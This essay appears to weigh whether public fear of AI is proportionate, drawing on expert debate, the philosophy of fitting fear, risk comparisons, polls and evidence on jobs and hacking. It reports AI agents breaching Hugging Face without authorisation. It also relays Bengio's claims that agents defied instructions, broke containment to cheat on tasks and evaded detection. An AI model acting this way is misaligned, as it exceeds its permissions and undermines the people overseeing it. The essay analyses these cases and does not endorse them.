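# Is Public Fear of AI Proportionate? Technological Optimism and Trust in Human Institutions

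## The argument for optimism about AI and the fears it answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as writing, programming, recognising faces or proving theorems. Some members of the public worry about their jobs or electricity bills, some about faked videos, and some about whether humanity will survive the technology. Several well-known scientists and investors answer that the fear is far greater than the danger warrants. They say that people have always been afraid of new inventions, that AI is a tool like any other, and that people will on the whole use it well. Other equally well-known scientists reply that these reassurances do not apply to a technology that can act by itself.

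### AI systems, agents and institutions

When people talk about AI today, they mostly mean large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers make one by taking a very large body of text, hiding words in it and training the program to predict what is missing, as the French computer scientist Yann LeCun explains in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. To write, the program works out a range of likely next words, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process produces essays, computer code and conversation. In May 2026 an AI system settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it, as Lichtenberg recounted in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026).

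Most users see little of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a typical manager who uses the models as a search engine and for help with emails. It contrasts this manager with an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who spends all day with rapidly improving systems and is sometimes spooked by them. The AI companies also use new models weeks before the public does, so some of their warnings concern progress that outsiders cannot yet check.

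An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. While a chatbot returns an answer and waits, an agent can run programs, look at the results and decide what to try next. The best-known case is alarming. In July 2026 a swarm of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached the open-source AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*.

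An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could come from a tyranny that people survive but can never overthrow. Most of the harms people expect from AI are much less severe. An attack that shut down a country's banks would be very serious, but the country could rebuild them.

An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles, such as a court, a market, a regulator, a laboratory or a treaty. Because the term is so broad, one person who trusts institutions to handle AI may be thinking of competition between companies, and another of an inspector who can close a company down.

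### How the fear reached politics

Stories in which a creation turns on its maker are much older than computers, and run from the Greek myth of Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. The specialist debate is newer, though Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* notes that the claims that caused a stir in 2026 had circulated for years. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the physicist Stephen Hawking's regular warnings.

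The audience for the debate over AI grew in 2023, after ChatGPT had given the public something to play with, as LeCun put it that year in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Some of the loudest warnings now came from people who had built the technology. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 prominent figures had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google so that he could speak more freely. He called AI an existential risk, though he thought a pause "utterly unrealistic". In late May he headed the signatories of a 22-word statement, printed by Fortune (2023), asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also signed it.

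The rebuttals came quickly. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, described the public conversation as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia" in an essay published by his firm, a16z. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea of an existential threat "preposterous". His dissent carried weight because he, Hinton and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the same body of work. Newspapers call the three the godfathers of AI. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of them who is not deeply concerned about the technology's risks.

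Eliezer Yudkowsky's view is the furthest from LeCun's. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human being, would kill everyone no matter who built it.

Until the summer of 2026, most public anger at AI concerned visible harms: lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. The Hugging Face breach had already alarmed Washington when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September after four months at the company. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The episode drew 142 million views on X alone, by Axios' count. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance of AI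 wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Politicians took sides within days, and not along party lines. Bernie Sanders, a senator on the left who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called a briefing for colleagues. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and a leading advocate of beating China in AI, said the risks were frightening and that the technology needed guardrails. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of slower development, and Altman agreed with him. President Donald Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs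 is a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had also described the risks as overblown. Bengio argued the opposite on September 23, saying in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the race between AI companies is a product of their own choices, not a law of nature.

Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped to shape important races in the November election that gave Democrats control of Congress, and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had given $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

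A vote against a data centre may express a fear of extinction, a dislike of large technology companies, or a worry about the electricity bill, so it is easy to read too much into such votes. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, yet one Republican pollster found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at one per cent, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). A campaign adviser said at the same event that the voters he heard from were angry about a world spinning out of their control, not about any one thing AI had done.

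### The case for optimism, step by step

The reasons that LeCun, Andreessen and others give for calling the fear misplaced fit together into one argument:

1. People have feared new technologies before, and they were mostly wrong.
2. AI is a tool, so its effects depend on the people who use it.
3. People and their institutions mostly use tools well, and they correct their mistakes.
4. So strong fear of AI is out of proportion to the danger, and optimism is justified.

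Lines 1 to 3 are premises and line 4 is the conclusion.

**Past fears.** LeCun says people naturally fear any change that threatens the world they know. He recalls that people once expected electricity to kill everyone and believed that train passengers could not breathe above 50 kilometres an hour. Andreessen makes the stronger claim that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, meaning public alarm far out of proportion to the threat. But even he grants that many of those technologies also led to bad outcomes, which is why the premise says "mostly". Bregman (2026) gives the main reply in *Yes, you should panic about AI*. He argues that forecasts about AI itself are the better test, and that for a decade the people who raised the alarm have been right and those who dismissed it have been wrong.

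**AI as a tool.** In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun says he sees "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions. He considers it another set of tools that makes people more efficient. Andreessen writes that people own and control AI, like any other technology. On this view, people are responsible for its accidents, and LeCun applied that reasoning to the Hugging Face breach. He told Forlini that the agents did what OpenAI's staff had asked and that the fault lay in the leaky "sandboxes", the sealed-off computing environments that should have held them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident. Bengio replies that in recent months agents have acted against their instructions, broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to escape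 detection, so the user's wishes no longer determine what the system does.

**Good use and correction.** LeCun's favourite example is the jet engine. Engineers refined the turbojet over decades, without ever discovering a general principle that makes it safe, until a two-engine plane could carry people halfway round the world. He expects them to make AI safe in the same gradual way, adjusting its guardrails whenever a system does something unexpected. He adds that defensive AI can counter hostile AI because bad people will not have better technology than good people. The main reply is that trial and error harms people and takes time. TIME's editors attached a note to his example saying that thousands of passengers died along the way, and Bengio warns in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI is advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks.

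The premises do not establish the conclusion without a judgement about what is at stake. LeCun compared AI with the printing press, which spread misinformation but brought such large benefits that a society might choose to live with the risks. He accepted that this weighing of risks and benefits does not work for anyone who thinks the risk is existential, and called that belief "a big jump". Hinton holds that belief, and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. A long record of mostly harmless inventions offers little reassurance to someone who accepts a figure like that.

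### Who holds which premise

The four lines of argument combine claims from several authors, few of whom would accept all four as stated. The two most prominent optimists, Andreessen and LeCun, disagree about what kind of tool AI is. Andreessen holds that an AI system has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. LeCun expects future systems to pursue goals and possibly be smarter than people, and he relies on engineers to build obedience into those goals. In 2024 he conceded that critics who call large language models uncontrollable are right. He was confident in a different design, which he was still working on.

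They also trust different institutions. Andreessen trusts markets and suspects regulators, since he thinks large companies end up writing the rules to suit themselves. LeCun speaks of democracy and free speech, and wants developers to publish their systems openly so that nobody controls them all. His own greatest fear, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, is that a few companies with closed systems will come to control what everyone reads and hears.

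Beyond the numbered argument, LeCun argues that superintelligence will not arrive in a single event, because engineers will first build systems about as clever as a cat and work upwards. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He says that social species such as chimpanzees and wolves have that wish, while orangutans lack it despite being nearly as clever as people. If these claims are right, the danger is small regardless of what happened with trains and electricity.

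The people who warn about AI are just as divided. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence to be fatal. Bengio is confident that researchers can create AI that stays under human control, and he asks for licences, compulsory liability insurance and international agreements to give them time. Hinton thinks developers could still make AI systems that care about people, and complains that hardly anyone is trying. He regards the systems as new "beings" rather than tools.

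Some critics reject both camps. Lichtenberg reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Hinton by calling language models interactive fiction, trained to predict the words of real beings. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the news media treating industry insiders as experts, whether they promise wonders or catastrophe. Prospect argues that the two kinds of insider have more in common than they suppose, because both proclaim the awesome power of what the industry sells. A reader persuaded by this view would think the fear of extinction misplaced but would have no particular reason for optimism.

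## What makes a fear proportionate

People who disagree about whether the public fears AI too much usually disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they can also disagree about what makes fear proportionate to a danger. Philosophers of emotion have studied this question with smaller examples, such as sharks, lotteries and lost savings.

### Shape and size

The American philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish two ways in which an emotion can fail to match its object. It has the wrong shape if it presents the object as having a feature that the object lacks. Terror of a harmless insect has the wrong shape because it presents the insect as dangerous. An emotion has the wrong size if the object does have the feature but the feeling is too strong or too weak for it. A fear is therefore proportionate if its object is a real danger and its strength matches the size of that danger.

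A fear can be disproportionate because it is too weak, although people who use the word nearly always mean that the fear is too strong. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, imagines learning of a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feeling only the twinge he might feel when his niece is about to stub her toe. He argues that anyone who thinks this twinge fits the danger must explain why the faintest anxiety could fit any danger, when the most intense anxiety clearly could not. Feeling nothing would be a mismatch for the same reason. So LeCun's calm about AI has to fit the danger, just as Hinton's alarm does.

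Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, defines danger as a probability, above zero and below one, of harm to something valued, such as another person's life or a way of living. Certain harm falls outside this definition, and Blatter thinks dread or despair suits it better than fear. On this account, dread or despair would also suit someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone better than fear would. Danger defined this way should grow with both the probability and the severity of the harm, which are usually multiplied together.

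The harms that the public fears from AI differ in probability and severity, so the same person may fear unemployment about as much as the danger merits but fear extinction far too much or far too little.

The number of frightened people does not settle whether a fear is proportionate either. Olson (2023), in *Rational Sentimentalism*, explains that in D'Arms and Jacobson's theory, a thing is fearsome when it merits fear, whether or not it frightens anyone. Olson objects that they never make clear how people find out what merits an emotion. The objection seems weaker for fear than for disgust or shame, because people can at least try to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

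### Fitting, warranted and prudent fear

A fear is fitting if the danger is real, warranted if the evidence supports believing so, and prudent if feeling the fear does good. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a fear can meet some of these standards and fail others. A bather sees what looks like a shark swimming alongside and is afraid. If the shark is real, the fear is fitting. If it is a realistic remote-controlled replica, the fear is not fitting but is still warranted, because the bather has good evidence of a shark. If the shark is real but the bather panics, thrashes about and attracts it, the fear is fitting and warranted but imprudent. A mistaken fear can also do good by accident, as when a child stays safe by avoiding a flooded quarry that he thinks is haunted.

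The bather could in principle find out whether the shark was real. Nobody can yet do that with the largest dangers people expect from AI, so the argument over whether the fear is fitting becomes an argument over whether the evidence warrants it. Blatter uses an example to show how closely fittingness and warrant are connected. An investor's broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, and then the investor's phone battery dies. Panic seems clearly warranted, but the investor knows that the money is already either lost or safe, so there is no longer a real chance of losing it. If danger requires a real chance of loss, the panic cannot be fitting, and the investor cannot reasonably think it is. Defining danger as the investor's own suspicion that the money is gone would make every sincere fear fitting, however silly. Blatter therefore stops defining warranted fear as fear that a person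 has reason to think fitting, and instead explains fittingness in terms of warrant.

This matters for AI because the question of whether engineers can control a given kind of system may already have an answer that nobody knows. In that case, "Either it is safe or it isn't" would reassure people no more than it reassures the investor.

Low probability alone does not make a fear misplaced. In a case that Fritz calls Terrible Lottery, your name is in a draw with 999 blank slips. If it is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety is fitting at those odds, and Fritz thinks some would still be fitting at one in 100,000. (By "fitting" he means that it matches the person's evidence, which is what "warranted" means here.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, treats fear of flying as unfitting because accidents are so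 rare. The distinction between a fear's shape and its size removes most of the conflict, because slight unease on take-off suits the danger even though terror would be too strong.

Fritz concludes from the lottery that everyone has grounds for far more anxiety than anyone could bear, because cancer, war, redundancy and identity theft are all bad and all uncertain. Anxiety is unpleasant, and it helps mainly by making people gather information and act cautiously, which is useful only when they can change something. Fritz gives the example of waiting five minutes for the result of a loved one's operation after the surgeon has finished, when anxiety suits the situation but achieves nothing. He considers the reply that having feelings that match the truth is good for people, but doubts that this is often worth the distress.

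By this standard, an AI engineer or a senator has more reason to feel afraid than a retired teacher, although all three face the same danger. But Fritz's test concerns the frightened person's own well-being, and the fear of millions of voters can push a government to act even if it benefits none of them individually. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, cites the philosopher Lisa Tessman on such traits, which help a political cause but burden the people who have them.

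The harm a fear does is also not evidence that the danger is small. If worrying about AI only makes people miserable, that may be a good reason to advise them against it, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. D'Arms and Jacobson describe a closely related error, the moralistic fallacy, which is to conclude that an emotion does not fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it.

### A comparison with road deaths

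Fear has no unit of measurement, so nobody can directly check whether a fear is as strong as the danger merits. But people can compare dangers, and if two dangers are about the same size, fears of them should be about equally strong.

As an illustration, if AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, each person who would otherwise live through the period would have a 1 per cent chance of dying this way. If the risk were the same every year, the yearly chance would be about 3.3 in 10,000. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put US road deaths in 2024 at a little over 39,000, or about 1.15 per 10,000 people in a population of about 340 million. On these figures, AI would be nearly three times as likely as a road accident to kill a given American in a given year.

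| Chance of extinction over 30 years | Yearly chance of death for each person | Compared with the US road risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 0.033 in 10,000 | about one thirty-fifth |
| 1 per cent | 3.3 in 10,000 | nearly three times |
| 10 per cent | 35 in 10,000 | about 30 times |

The yearly risk of dying from AI equals the risk of dying on American roads if the chance of extinction over the 30 years is about a third of 1 per cent. For someone who accepts the figure of 0.01 per cent, a year of AI is less dangerous than a fortnight on American roads, and lying awake over it would be an overreaction. At 10 per cent, the bottom of Hinton's range, the yearly risk would be more than double the current death rate from all causes among Americans aged 25 to 34. A person who believed that and felt only mild concern would be underreacting.

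The comparison assumes that people fear road accidents about as much as they should, but many drivers probably fear them too little. It also assumes a constant risk, although the danger from AI would presumably change as the systems became more capable. Finally, it leaves out benefits. People accept the risk of driving because it gets them somewhere, and AI may save lives by speeding up medical research.

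Road deaths happen separately and in similar numbers each year, while extinction would happen once. A 1 per cent chance of extinction over 30 years works out at more than 110,000 expected American deaths a year, but no actual year would match that average, because extinction would kill either everyone or no one.

The sum also leaves out future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time. If Parfit is right, counting only the deaths of people now alive omits most of the loss.

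Uncertainty about the probability also matters. Someone might be 90 per cent confident that the chance of extinction is 0.01 per cent, but give a 10 per cent weight to the view that it is 10 per cent. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 per cent plus 0.1 × 10 per cent, or about 1 per cent. Although she thinks the pessimists are probably wrong, by her own estimate AI is still more dangerous to her than the roads. A high estimate can dominate the result even when it is badly supported, so she should ask what evidence justifies giving the pessimists' view a 10 per cent weight.

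### Why people fear some dangers too much and others too little

Few people make calculations like these. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the American psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, such as how new each one was and whether people chose to run it. Two factors accounted for much of the pattern in their ratings. One was dread risk, which is how uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary a hazard seems. The other was unknown risk, which is how new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science it seems. Dread in particular predicted how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard. In one of these studies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles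 first.

AI is new, hard to understand and, in the stories people tell about it, uncontrollable. Slovic's work therefore suggests that the public would strongly fear AI whether the danger was large or small. But a dreaded, unfamiliar hazard can also be very dangerous. Slovic also did not think the public was simply wrong, because death counts leave out things people reasonably care about, such as who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it.

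In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for a distortion in which people attend to how bad a vivid outcome would be and almost ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a short, painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and only $10 when it was 99 per cent. When the threat was a $20 penalty, the answers were $1 and $18, which follow the odds closely. A film about killer robots could similarly make an audience as frightened by a tiny chance as by a large one.

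Knowing the odds does not always make a fear proportionate. Olson notes that many people with a severe fear of flying know that a plane crash is much less likely than a car crash.

Other habits of mind make fear too weak. Slovic and his colleagues found that people cared little about seat belts when told the chance of dying on a single car trip, one in several million. They were more willing to wear one when told the chance over a lifetime of driving, about one in a hundred. Stating the same risk from AI as "1 per cent over 30 years" or "3.3 in 10,000 a year" may well change how frightening it sounds.

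People also respond weakly to scale. In an American survey, three groups were asked what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested an extreme case, extinction, by putting a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. Most did not see the step from a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people to one that kills everyone as a greater loss than the step from no catastrophe to one that kills 80 per cent. Most did when asked to assume that humanity would otherwise have a very long and good future.

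These distortions have opposite effects on fear of AI. Vivid images of robots turning on their makers should increase it, but people can hardly picture the death of eight billion people, which should reduce it. Identifying a bias therefore doesn't show whether the public is too frightened or not frightened enough.

### Jonas's rule and Sunstein's objection

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people had a duty to overcome their numbness to distant harm. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he observed that we fear nearby dangers without trying, while the fate of people not yet born leaves most of us unmoved. Ferguson links this to Aristotle's remark that people do not fear what is very far off. Jonas wanted people to deliberately imagine the distant catastrophe and let the thought affect them. He called this a "heuristics of fear", a way of discovering what we value by noticing what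 we would hate to lose.

Jonas also proposed a rule for choosing between forecasts. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, quotes the passages from which one can put the argument together:

1. Modern technology can destroy humanity, which earlier tools could not.
2. People cannot predict its long-term effects well enough to know whether it will.
3. Nobody may gamble with the existence or the essential nature of humanity as a whole.
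4. So when a forecast of doom competes with a forecast of bliss, the forecast of doom should have priority.

The rule is about how to act, and people can follow it without thinking the gloomy forecast more likely. It depends mostly on line 3, which Jonas presents as an axiom. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes his reason for putting survival first, which is that without human beings there would be no responsibility in the world. Jonas called fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for what is good, but he did not want it to decide everything, and he accepted that what people fear most is not always what most deserves fear.

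In a passage that Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes, he also argues that a prophet of doom speaks to prevent the doom, so it is unjust to mock him when things turn out well. This is fair to the prophet, but it makes his warnings hard to check, since a successful warning and a false alarm can both end with no disaster.

According to Dinneen, scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although he never used the term. The strong form of the principle requires governments to act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version forbids every option, because precautions also carry risks. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that delays a drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of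 the disease. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A pause in AI development might likewise delay a cure or let a less careful developer take the lead.

A follower of Jonas can answer that Jonas's rule concerns total losses, and that a delayed cure is a terrible loss but not a total one. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe, particularly when nobody can assign it a probability, provided that governments also weigh the downsides of the precautions. The two sides still disagree when inaction could also lead to total loss. If a pause in AI development left humanity without a defence against an engineered plague, both pausing and continuing would carry a forecast of doom, and the only way to choose would be to ask which was more likely.

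Jonas's rule also has no minimum probability. He thought that knowing a disaster to be possible was enough for discovering moral principles. A government that set policy this way would be treating what Sunstein calls probability neglect as a duty.

Precaution can threaten freedom as well as prosperity. Jonas suggested that an ecological emergency might call for a benign tyranny, and even for what Plato called a noble lie. Dinneen reads these suggestions as warnings, meant to frighten readers into changing their habits while they still have a choice. If a government took them literally, it might create a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

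### Judging a feeling and judging a policy

At the World Economic Forum in 2019, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg told her audience she wanted them to panic and then act. Ferguson reads this partly as a demand for panic itself. But the panic and the action need separate defences. Whether someone's fear is apt depends on the danger, the person's evidence and the fear's effects. A policy should be judged by how much it would reduce the danger, what it would cost, and what else the government could do with the money.

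Whether a fear is well founded doesn't determine whether the law it leads to is good. A well-founded fear can lead to a national ban that merely moves the work abroad. A voter whose only source is the *Terminator* films might support a rule that companies must report serious accidents with AI, and the rule might be worth having anyway.

A policy also covers many people at once, so a risk too small to justify much fear in any one person can still justify government spending. If the risk of dying from AI is 0.01 per cent over 30 years, each American's yearly risk is about one in 300,000. Across 340 million people, that comes to roughly 1,100 expected deaths a year. When the US Department of Transportation decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost, it values each death prevented at about $13 million. By that standard, removing the risk from AI would be worth nearly $15 billion a year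 to the United States, without counting anyone abroad or anyone not yet born.

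## What the public fears about AI and how large the dangers are

Most Americans polled about AI in 2026 were concerned about it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and found that 52 per cent felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 per cent felt more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern and excitement separately in a telephone poll of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. Eighty per cent were very or somewhat concerned, and 35 per cent were very or somewhat excited. Fifty-five per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025.

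After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, pollsters began to ask more about catastrophe. CBS and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most were worried AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more were worried people would use it to harm others. A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September asked which of the two worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to cause harm while 33 per cent chose autonomous agents causing it. In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

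In October the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow", AP reported. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, published by The Pulse of NH, reports a poll of 2,545 adults that ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos conducted between 9 and 13 October. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 per cent that it would cause people to lose the ability to make their own decisions and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality. A third saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction.

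Public concern about AI has risen less dramatically since 2021 than headlines suggest. Pew's "more concerned" group grew from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was the same size in 2026. Concern has kept growing only among adults under 30, 55 per cent of whom now choose that answer. The trend differs on other survey questions. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favourable after two years of improvement, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to about four in ten.

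Americans are also unusually worried about AI. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea and a median of 34 per cent across all the countries. Findings from American polls may therefore not hold for most of the world.

### What the answers measure

The Pew Research Center questionnaire offers three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The "more concerned" group therefore includes people who are slightly uneasy about AI and not at all excited by it, as well as people who are too worried to sleep. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens pick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, the top choices were "cautious" (54 per cent), "concerned" (47 per cent) and "sceptical" (38 per cent), all of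 which are milder than terror. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll about whether people believed that AI could destroy humanity. People can believe this about AI, as they can about nuclear weapons, and still feel little fear from day to day.

People call a risk high if the harm is likely, or if it is so bad that even a small chance is too much. A 5 per cent chance of rain is a low risk, but a 5 per cent chance that a plane will crash is a high one. The third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction could therefore have almost any probability in mind.

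Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In the October poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, which left almost nobody undecided. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September also asked about AI's effect on society, but let people say they were unsure. Only 39 per cent called the effect negative and 11 per cent called it positive, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. About half had no opinion or gave none, so many of the people in the October majority probably don't hold their view strongly.

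Many worried people also use AI and like what it does for them. In the October poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally and 49 per cent said it was bad. Half of the adults in Quinnipiac's March poll had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom AP interviewed, prepares assignments with AI and is deeply concerned about what it does to children. Her use and her concern are compatible, just as a driver can worry about traffic pollution. Others see little effect of AI on their own lives. In an April poll reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 43 per cent of voters said it made no difference to them personally.

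Ignorance does not seem to explain the worry. In a Quinnipiac poll, 50 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited. Respondents rated their own knowledge, though, and some may have overrated it.

### Jobs

In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. Quinnipiac similarly found that 70 per cent of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

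The share of people worried about AI's effect on jobs is higher when the question covers their whole household. In a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41 per cent of workers were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53 per cent of Americans were worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work (Konduparty, 2026).

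People can reasonably fear for the job market without fearing for their own jobs. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who had expected to keep theirs.

So far, the damage economists can detect is concentrated among the young. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University studied occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that since late 2022 French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but it found no fall in total employment. This would be consistent with firms hiring fewer beginners and keeping their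 existing staff.

A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the drop. The same could be true in other countries, although the French comparison between exposed and less exposed occupations makes it harder to blame the economy as a whole.

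AI has not caused mass unemployment, but students about to look for a first job in an occupation exposed to AI have some reason to worry. The young are also the most pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81 per cent of adults born since 1997 expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57 per cent of those born before 1946. Blue-collar workers were about as pessimistic as white-collar workers, at 73 and 71 per cent, even though today's language models mostly do office work. Some people therefore seem to fear for the wrong jobs, at least for now. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. Such trucks may come, but we cannot tell when from studies of current hiring.

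Nobody can yet tell whether the 20-year forecast is right. In 2026, many firms were still working out what AI could do for them, so that year's hiring figures would look much the same whether large job losses were coming in 2035 or never.

### Hacking, fraud and fakes

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute had tested whether the two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network. Both succeeded without help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

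The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, while a real company might notice the intruder and shut it out. But the network had no deliberately planted weakness, so the models had to find their own way in.

Clubic reported that people and AI systems had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of known flaws, and that share has hardly changed. But if the share holds steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, and 1.4 per cent of 100,000 is 1,400. How much harm follows depends on how quickly software makers repair the flaws that matter.

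Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI were already rising before the latest AI models appeared, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys specialists, expects losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many panellists expected deception to drive the increase, through faked voices and messages written for a particular victim, so people who fear a break-in at their bank but trust a phone call from a relative may be overlooking the greater danger.

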